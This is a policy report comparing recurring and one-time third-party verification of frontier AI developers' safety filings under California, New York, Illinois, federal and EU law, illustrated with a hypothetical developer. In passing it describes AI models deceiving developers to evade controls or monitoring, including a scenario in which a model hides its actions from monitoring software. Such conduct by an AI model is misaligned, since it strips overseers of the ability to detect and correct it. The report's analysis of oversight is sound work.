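# Independent Verification of Recurring Safety and Compute Reports by AI Developers

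## What AI developers report to regulators and what it means to verify a report

California and New York have passed laws that require the companies training the most powerful AI models to report on how they keep those models from causing large-scale harm. Most of these duties recur. A company publishes or files a new document every quarter, every year, whenever it releases a model, or whenever something goes badly wrong. The company writes these reports about itself, largely from records that outsiders cannot see.

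In third-party verification, a body that is neither the developer nor the regulator (a verifier) compares the developer's statements with the supporting evidence. Suppose that someone independent examines a developer once, when it first comes under a law that requires recurring reports, and certifies that it meets the requirements. The legislature could then require verification of every later report, require it for only some, or rely on the initial certification and punish any developer it later catches lying.

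California and New York currently require neither an initial certification nor an audit. Their laws are therefore a useful baseline for what developers must report when nobody is required to check the reports.

### Who has to report

California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53. The governor approved it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, replaced the earlier text with one that follows California's closely, often word for word. The act's duties apply from January 1, 2027.

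Both laws cover a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They place heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Both legislatures were concerned with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model escapes the control of its developer or user, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

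### What they report, to whom and when

Most of the other documents depend on the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer publishes the framework on its website and must review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither statute requires the developer to send the framework to a regulator, although New York's office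 may add that duty by rule.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day of release. The report must cover basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to fulfil their framework. A developer can include all this in the system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a model. It also has considerable influence over when a report is due, because its own framework describes how it decides that a modification is substantial.

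Some risk arises before release, while a company is using a model internally. Large developers therefore send the state periodic summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. In New York, they go every three months to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and that office must agree to any other schedule. The department currently wants each summary within 30 days after the calendar quarter ends, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Both statutes exempt the summaries from public-records requests, so the public does not see them.

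Incident reports are also confidential. Four events count as a "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

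California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, both states require the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York this warning does not replace the 72-hour report, according to state guidance cited in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The public will get only an anonymised yearly digest, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

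Only New York requires registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years, or sooner if a model changes hands or the information materially changes. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and expects developers to register by January 1, 2027. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its principal owners and its contact people. It contains nothing about safety, so registration is not an initial certification, and the list the office publishes shows only which developers have filed.

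A compute report is a statement to a regulator of the computing power used to train a model or held in a data centre. Neither statute requires one. This is a little odd, since a compute figure determines whether a developer is covered, and the developer calculates that figure itself. The National Law Review sensibly advises companies to record their computing assumptions in a "coverage memorandum", but the memorandum stays in the company's files. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

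### What stands behind the reports today

California and New York rely mainly on penalties. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, so smaller companies have reporting duties but face no fines for breaching them under the same laws.

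This comes close to self-attestation, a developer's own signed statement that its report is true, with penalties if it is false. Neither statute requires an executive to sign the safety reports, though a signature would make it easier to hold a particular person responsible. The weakness is that penalties depend on the Attorney General finding out that a report is false. Employees may help, and SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a substantial danger or a violation. Both state offices must review developers' incident reports, but neither statute requires them to review the quarterly summaries or requires developers to show anyone the records used to write those summaries.

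*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's approach more favorably. According to the report, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and it empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. The first part is plainly in the statute. The second seems a generous reading of a text that lets the Attorney General sue and the Office of Emergency Services receive reports. The report also says that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which is perhaps where the verification is supposed to come from.

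New York has gone somewhat further in practice. Its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. A new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state office review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. But the statute does not make a developer's filing depend on the centre's findings. Of the three states, only Illinois will add independent compliance audits, which SB 315 introduces from the start of 2027.

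### Four things a verifier might check

People who call for AI developers' reports to be "verified" can mean quite different things. For example, an imaginary developer, Larkfield, is large enough for every duty above to apply. In its second-quarter summary, it reports that it tested its newest internal model four times for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that the model stayed below the company's danger threshold each time.

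A verifier could check this by asking for the logs of the four tests, confirming that they are from the right model, and comparing the scores with the threshold. The work is narrow because the report specifies what to check.

The verifier could also check that Larkfield left nothing material out. If another team ran a fifth test and the model crossed the threshold, the report could omit that test and still describe the other four accurately. To find the omission, the verifier would have to start from the company's computing records and staff, rather than the report, and work out what the report should have included. This requires far broader access, as well as judgement, because the law calls for a summary, which is meant to leave most things out.

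The verifier could also check whether Larkfield followed its framework. Suppose the framework commits the company to running this test with the model's safety filters switched off, and to getting the head of safety's approval before engineers use the model widely. The verifier would look for evidence that it did both. This is a compliance audit, and it could find a failure even if the quarterly summary is accurate and complete.

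Finally, a verifier could ask whether the safeguards are good enough, for example whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the test would reveal a dangerous capability if the model had one. This adequacy assessment needs people who could have designed the test themselves, and competent people may disagree about the answer.

The two statutes ban false statements, and the word "misleading" should cover at least some omissions. A large developer also faces a penalty simply for breaking its own framework. But neither statute sets a level of safety that a framework must achieve, so a developer that publishes an undemanding framework and follows it appears to comply with the law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have circulated a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which licensed private verifiers would check compliance and also judge whether the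 developer's risk mitigation is adequate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Auditors also distinguish two levels of verification. Under reasonable assurance, the verifier gathers enough evidence to state, with high but not absolute confidence, that the report is correct in all material respects. Under limited assurance, the verifier does less work, mostly questioning staff and checking for unusual figures, and concludes only that it found nothing to suggest the report is materially wrong.

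These terms fit the first three jobs better than the fourth. An accountant can give reasonable assurance that Larkfield ran four tests. It is much less clear what would count as reasonable assurance that a model will not help someone build a weapon, because the science of testing for that risk is so unsettled.

### One developer's year

The table follows Larkfield, which does business in both states, through 2027. To save trouble, Larkfield sends California its quarterly summaries on New York's timetable. It releases a model in March and revises its framework in June. On August 16, its engineers discover that a model in everyday internal use has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software, seriously enough to count as a critical safety incident.

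The last three columns show which entries a verifier would check under each design. All three designs begin with the same examination in January because the dispute is about what comes later. The selective design could follow many rules. In this example, the regulator picks one later report a year at random, and an incident triggers a check of the incident report and the next quarterly summary.

| Due in 2027 | Report | Who receives it | Every cycle | Initial certification only | Selective |
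|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Registration | New York; list of filers is public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| January 1 | Framework in force | Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| January 30 | Internal-use summary, last quarter of 2026 | California, in confidence | Yes | No | No |
| March 9 | Transparency report, new model | Public | Yes | No | No |
| April 30 | Internal-use summary, first quarter | Both states, in confidence | Yes | No | Yes, by lot |
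| July 7 | Revised framework with justification | Public | Yes | No | No |
| July 30 | Internal-use summary, second quarter | Both states, in confidence | Yes | No | No |
| August 19 and 31 | Incident report | New York, then California, in confidence | Yes, after filing | No | Yes, after filing |
| September 20 | Transparency report, modified model | Public | Yes | No | No |
| October 30 | Internal-use summary, third quarter | Both states, in confidence | Yes | No | Yes, after the incident |

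A verifier checks ten entries under the first design, two under the second and five under the third. One audit can cover several entries. Under the federal draft, for example, audits would take place every six months, and each could cover everything the developer had filed since the last one. A law that also required compute reports would add at least one more entry, most naturally in March alongside the new model.

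Timing limits even the most thorough verification design. Nobody can properly verify an incident report within 72 hours, and Larkfield should not delay filing until a verifier has finished, so verification has to follow the filing. The timing is harder to settle for the March transparency report. Requiring verification before publication would delay the model's release, but allowing it afterwards would leave customers using the model for weeks while relying on a report that only Larkfield has checked.

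The initial-certification column also assumes that the law certifies the company. If the law certified each model instead, Larkfield's March release would need its own check, and legislators would have to decide whether September's modified version was a new model or the old one. For a developer that releases models every few months, certifying each one once could take nearly as much work as checking every cycle. July's revised framework, in which Larkfield could have raised its danger threshold, would still go unchecked.

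## The case for verifying every reporting cycle

An initial certification can cover only what exists when the verifier arrives. Larkfield's January examination could not have covered the model it released in March, the framework it revised in June or the four cyberattack tests in its second-quarter summary. Each later report contains new claims, which outsiders usually cannot check because the evidence is confidential. Supporters of verification in every cycle also expect it to improve the reports, because a company that knows someone will compare its summary with the test logs has a reason to get the summary right before filing it.

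*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. It recommends that outside experts with deep access to non-public information verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. That covers all four jobs a verifier might do for Larkfield. Several of the paper's 48 authors come from organizations that could carry out such audits and so might benefit from the recommendation.

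Proponents of independent verification argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because some details should stay secret to avoid helping an attacker, and others mean little to anyone but a specialist. They also object to companies "grading their own homework". The people who judge whether a model is safe work for a company that wants to release it, so managers may press them to narrow their tests or sign off early. Even without pressure, a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts.

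The paper says only that anticipating a review "may" encourage developers to invest in stronger safeguards earlier, a more cautious claim than some people make when they repeat the argument. Its evidence mostly shows that outsiders find problems. Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues in unreleased models, and the developers dealt with them before release. This is decent evidence that outside testing is useful, but weaker evidence that companies write more accurate reports when they expect an audit, since the testers were examining models rather than checking reports.

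The authors also argue that audits must recur because AI systems change often. A developer can give a model a new tool, relax a filter or send some users to a different version without training anything new. They therefore want "living assessments, not stale PDFs", and warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

But they would have auditors periodically conduct in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, rather than audit every document afresh. Software would monitor what changes daily, and a major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review. Each finding would come with a list of its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true. The paper is therefore a strong argument against a certificate that never expires, but a somewhat weaker one for having a verifier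 read every quarterly summary.

One reason to make audits compulsory is that if only some developers take part, the careful ones pay for audits while the public remains exposed to risks from careless developers who opt out.

A narrower proposal may be easier to put into practice. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider the compliance audit described earlier, in which an outsider assesses whether a company is following its own framework. They expect these reviews to increase compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They acknowledge that reviews can leak sensitive information, cost money and damage a company's reputation, but think practices from other industries could partly solve these problems. For each practical question, such as who should do the review and what the reviewer should see,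 they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option. Legislators have mostly chosen compliance audits over the broader version.

### How deep each audit would go

The value of a repeated check depends on what the verifier does each time. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be and what the auditor still has to assume.

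| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months, at least | Some of the systems' internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
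| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | The full internals of every model, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company's infrastructure, short-notice inspections, several separate audit teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

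The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-4 necessary only where the stakes are very high, for example to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

An AAL-1 auditor checking Larkfield's second-quarter summary could run its own tests on the model and notice if it was plainly more dangerous than the company claimed. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of Larkfield's tests to confirm that the company had conducted them as described. It could also catch Larkfield choosing favorable results in the areas it examined, which might be enough to find the omitted fifth test. But if managers deliberately kept that test out of the records the auditor sampled, finding it would probably take AAL-3.

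An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a separate audit of each quarterly summary would run into the next. An AAL-1 audit might fit within a quarter, but it relies heavily on the company's own account, which is what is in doubt. Checking every cycle in useful depth therefore probably means keeping the same verifier in place to check each new report as it arrives. An annual audit could still cover four summaries together, but the first would go unverified for most of a year.

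### What Illinois will require

Illinois has enacted the first annual audit requirement in the country. The state Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text, requires an audit of whether the developer has complied with certain duties, which an auditor might complete without testing a model. News coverage made the requirement sound more intrusive than it is. For example, the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes "independent inspections of AI systems".

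Illinois requires audits only of large frontier developers, which it defines as California and New York do. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Transparency reports and quarterly summaries of internal-use risk have no such delay, so developers will file a year of reports in Illinois before anyone has to audit them. From 2028, a developer must hire an auditor every year, but the act does not specify which months an audit must cover or when the auditor must finish.

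The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. Whether these rules make the auditor independent enough is a separate question. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase refers to a large body of rules in financial auditing, but it is not obvious what it refers to in AI safety. The act also does not say whether the auditor must give limited or reasonable assurance.

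The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or use the developer's systems. An auditor could argue that "all materials" includes access to a model, but it would be better to settle the question than to argue it each year.

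In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real authority. The report names the people who worked on the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest and describes their methods. The lead auditor signs it, although nobody at the developer has to sign the underlying safety reports.

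Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks for access, the developer may still withhold anything the act allows it to redact, such as trade secrets. So the state's enforcers may see no more of the audit than the public does, unless they obtain the full text some other way. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

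**Penalties.** A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer covered, with revenue just over $500 million, the first penalty is at most about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. An unfavorable audit is not itself a violation, but it gives the Attorney General a list of the developer's material deviations. Breaking the framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk carries the same penalties as failing to have the audit done. The audit therefore partly fixes a weakness in California and New York, where enforcement depends on the Attorney General learning that a report is false. The act has no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

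### How much of the Illinois act the audit covers

Lawyers have read the audit duty in two ways. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, describes an audit of compliance with the act's "AI framework requirements". An auditor would have to check Larkfield's incident reports under the first, broader reading, but could ignore the quarterly summaries under the second.

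The Illinois General Assembly required an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10, so neither description quite matches the text. The section's heading, "Frontier AI framework", perhaps explains the narrow reading, but the section also contains the duties to publish transparency reports and send quarterly summaries, and the ban on materially false or misleading statements. The audit covers all of these, but not incident reports (section 15) or the registration statement (section 18).

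The strongest evidence for the broad reading is section 17, which lets developers comply through an equivalent federal law. To qualify, that law must require independent audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting, so the drafters may have thought Illinois already required both. But a clause about which federal laws count as equivalent seems a poor reason to ignore the words that create the duty.

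The audit covers some incident handling. A developer must describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and it must follow that framework. Larkfield's auditor could therefore examine how engineers dealt with the model that hid its actions in August. The auditor would not have to check whether the company reported the incident within 72 hours, or whether the report was true.

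### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal would create two separate checks. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. The draft was 269 pages long and might have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They introduced the safety provisions as a stand-alone bill on July 23 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill, H.R. 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*).

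The June draft had licensed verifiers both check compliance and judge adequacy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates these tasks. It requires an annual compliance audit, which needs no licensed verifier, and an ongoing adequacy assessment by an IVO, a government-licensed private verifier. The adequacy assessment applies only to the developers that spend the most.

Section 4(c) would require the compliance audit for large frontier developers, but the bill defines "large" differently from the states. Over the previous three years, the company and its affiliates must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had more than $50 million in revenue. This definition would cover a heavily funded laboratory with relatively low revenue, which the states' $500 million revenue test would miss. The first audit would be due a year after enactment or 90 days after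 the company qualified, whichever is later.

Much of section 4(c) closely follows the Illinois text, including the contents of the report and the 30 days for publication. It improves on Illinois by giving the auditor a right to timely access to records, personnel and systems as well as materials. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued. But the audit would cover only compliance with the developer's own framework, while the Illinois auditor must examine compliance with all of section 10.

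Section 5 would also require very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, to retain an IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This adequacy assessment is difficult because someone has to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack, and it is unclear whether a verifier is the right party to do that.

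The process would work as follows:

- The IVO decides how often to report, according to the risks, but must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over a private draft of the final report.
- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it is doing about any recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
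- Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends Commerce its own response, including the IVO's opinion and its finding on whether the developer has conformed to its framework. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report in that time.
- If the IVO decides that an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid, or that something the developer told Commerce in its response is no longer accurate, it has seven days to issue a supplemental report.
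- Commerce can order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident or a substantial change to a model.
- If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model.

This is much closer to what Brundage and colleagues want than the annual audits are, because new information can overturn an old finding before the next scheduled report. It would also take longer to begin, since the duty starts no earlier than a year after Commerce first licenses an IVO with the capacity to do the work. A shortage of verifiers could therefore postpone it indefinitely.

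The bill's prospects are uncertain. In mid-September it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought his AI bills could be combined in time for a possible floor vote in December. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Once enacted, it would displace much of the state legislation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the bill's targets, so Illinois could lose its broader audit requirement before anyone had carried out an audit.

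### New York's proposal

New York's pending amendment to the RAISE Act comes closest to requiring someone to verify what developers tell the government. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), on May 15, and it went to the Committee on Internet and Technology. Bills that do not pass by the end of 2026 expire with the legislature's two-year session, so this one too may have to be reintroduced in January.

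Each year, a large developer would hire a verifier to report on whether the developer had complied with its framework, where the framework was too vague to assess, and whether the developer's redactions were lawful. The verifier would also look for conflicts between its findings and the developer's statements about catastrophic risk, including those made to the state office and the Attorney General. To do this, it would see everything the developer had filed with the office.

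Suppose Larkfield told New York that it had run every cyberattack test with the safety filters off, as its framework requires. If the verifier found that staff had left the filters on, it would have to report both the framework violation and the conflict with Larkfield's statement. But the verifier compares statements only with its own findings, and its main task is to check framework compliance. It would therefore not catch a false statement about something it had no reason to examine.

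The bill would also give the state more control over disclosure. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary, and the state office could inspect the unredacted report on request. From 2029, developers could use only verifiers accredited by the office.

### What these audits would leave unchecked

The table compares what each text requires a verifier to examine. "No" means the text does not require the check, though an auditor might still do it.

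| Question | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | FRONTIER Act, section 5 | New York S. 10373 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are its safeguards good enough? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Is each transparency report true? | Yes, for material statements about catastrophic risk | No | No | Only where it conflicts with the verifier's findings |
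| Is each quarterly risk summary true? | Yes, for material statements about catastrophic risk | No | No | Only where it conflicts with the verifier's findings |
| Is each incident report true? | No | No | No, though Commerce can order an assessment after an incident | Only where it conflicts with the verifier's findings |
| Is the developer's figure for training compute correct? | No | No | No | No |

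Even the "yes" entries for Illinois need some caution. An auditor checking "substantial" compliance over a year would probably examine a sample of statements, as financial auditors do, and could easily miss a false sentence in one quarterly summary.

The federal compliance audit leaves the larger gap. Suppose Larkfield's framework requires it to investigate any test in which a model crosses the danger threshold. The model crosses it in the fifth test, and Larkfield investigates as promised but omits the test from its quarterly summary. A section 4(c) auditor could still correctly report full compliance, because the framework governs how Larkfield manages the risk, not what it tells the government. A framework could include a promise to report accurately, and Commerce might require one when it writes minimum standards for frameworks, but the bill itself does not.

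Other parts of the bill make up for some of this. Commerce would have to review every quarterly summary and incident report, although reading a summary cannot reveal a test that the summary omits. The bill also penalizes knowingly inaccurate statements in transparency reports, false information in registration statements, and material misrepresentations or omissions in a very large developer's responses to IVO assessments. None of these penalties covers the quarterly summaries. The government would have to prosecute false summaries under the general federal crime of knowingly lying to an agency, which is hard to prove against a company whose records nobody has checked.

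An IVO would be better placed to notice such an omission because it has continuing access to records and staff and would want to see every dangerous test result. But its task is to judge the safeguards. It must issue a supplemental report if the developer's response to an earlier assessment turns out to be misleading, but it has no such duty for the quarterly summaries. A one-sentence requirement that the IVO state whether the developer's filings since the last assessment were accurate and complete would mostly fix this, at least for very large developers.

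None of the four designs requires a compute report, so verifiers would have no regular figure to check, and a company that classifies itself as below the threshold would never be audited.

### Where the companies stand

Most major developers now support some form of outside scrutiny, but not necessarily these laws. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already backed third-party auditing. He may be right about the general idea, but the companies' public commitments are looser than the audits in Illinois or the FRONTIER Act.

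In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators working inside a company might well see more than an auditor who visits once a year. But these promises do not commit either company to support a legal duty to have its reports verified. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules that month, Reuters reported, but that does not mean it endorsed section 5, let alone a check on every filing.

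The White House accord of September 29 has a broader membership but is weaker, because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A signatory could comply fully and still oppose every bill discussed here.

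Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, has done much to get legislators to consider licensed private verifiers. Under its usual model, developers choose to be verified in return for some protection in lawsuits, which is quite different from requiring every large developer to undergo an audit. Bri Treece, who works at Fathom, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, but Brundage and colleagues state that authorship does not imply endorsement by anyone's employer. The same disclaimer applies to the co-authors from METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models and would be obvious candidates to do the auditing.

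## The case for verifying only an initial certification

A verifier who visits only once should examine how the developer produces its reports. In January, Larkfield's verifier would ask who designs the tests for dangerous capabilities, whether staff can delete an inconvenient result, how results reach the person who writes the quarterly summary, and whether the head of safety can stop a release. The argument is that if these processes are sound, later reports should be too, much as regulators approve a car design once and leave the manufacturer to build it. Larkfield would then sign each report itself, and the law would rely on penalties, whistleblowers and the regulator's own powers to deal with false reports.

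### Why one check might be enough

The best reason to verify only an initial certification is that very few people can do this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, reported in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few organizations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely in August 2025. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) still describes a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Staff who spend the spring rereading Larkfield's summaries cannot use that time to assess a developer that nobody has examined.

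The Forum also considers a review of test methods most valuable early, while the developer can still change the tests. This is a good argument for a thorough first visit. But the Forum concedes in the same report that a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the tests, and Larkfield will run most of its tests after the verifier has left.

A single check also means that outsiders see a developer's unreleased models and security arrangements only once. The Forum warns that repeating a developer's tests exactly may be impossible without revealing sensitive techniques. The advantage of a single check is smaller if the alternative is one verifier that stays in place for years, since Larkfield would mostly be dealing with people it had already vetted.

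Reports would also arrive sooner if nobody had to wait for a verifier. This matters mainly for transparency reports, because a verifier can check the other reports after filing.

The last reason is that having a verifier approve every summary could weaken the responsibility Larkfield's managers take for it. They may start writing for the verifier, and when a summary turns out to be false, they can say that the verifier missed it too. This worry is plausible. Under one of two laws on AI auditors that California enacted in September 2026, an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. But an initial certificate could give Larkfield the same excuse for years.

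All of these arguments assume that the verifier can recognize a sound method. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, doubts that test results reveal much outside the settings tested, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that they are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. A verifier can still confirm that Larkfield keeps honest logs, but it is much harder to certify that the tests behind those logs measure the right thing.

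### Who argues for it

None of the industry groups discussed here asks for exactly this arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum's position is closer to selective verification, because it wants the depth of outside assessment to depend on the risk. A limited confirmation of the developer's work may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model near one might also need independent testing.

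The California Chamber of Commerce opposed a bill to register AI auditors. Its witness, Laura Bennett, called the bill "premature" because the field lacks objective standards for judging an auditor's work, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. The lack of standards is a reasonable objection to recurring audits, but it applies equally to an initial certification, which would depend entirely on one auditor's work.

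Other opponents want no outside check at all. In August 2025, the trade association TechNet (2025) and its allies asked California legislators to have the auditing requirements "fully deleted" from AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions rather than frontier models. They described the auditing industry as "virtually non-existent", warned that audits would expose proprietary information to competitors or foreign adversaries, and said developers were fully capable of assessing themselves.

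Supporters of an initial certification can share the coalition's concerns about cost and secrecy, but unlike the coalition, they think an outsider must establish at least once that a company's self-assessments deserve trust. A shortage of auditors is a good reason to ration audits or start slowly, but it does not make self-assessments more accurate.

### The EU's certificates for high-risk systems

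The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives a better idea of how certification might work. Its certificates cover some "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. The act regulates frontier models in a separate chapter, which requires no certificate.

The certificates come from a "notified body", an organization that a member state has authorized to assess products. Many high-risk systems don't need a certificate. Under Article 43, a company selling software that screens job applicants assesses the software itself. A company selling a biometric system must use a notified body unless it has fully applied official standards or specifications, in which case it may assess the system itself. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the assessment follows those rules.

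Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system (the procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI) and the technical documentation for each system. It can see the provider's training and testing data, and it must run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. If it still cannot reach a conclusion, it can ask for access to the model.

Article 44 of the EU AI Act limits certificates to four years for the uses the act lists as high-risk, including biometrics, and five years for AI in products such as medical devices. The notified body can renew a certificate only after a reassessment. If it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time.

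The notified body also periodically audits whether the provider still follows the approved procedures while the certificate is valid, and it may test the certified systems again. The provider must tell the notified body about any planned change to those procedures, and about any change to a system that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but changes to systems that keep learning after release are exempt if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

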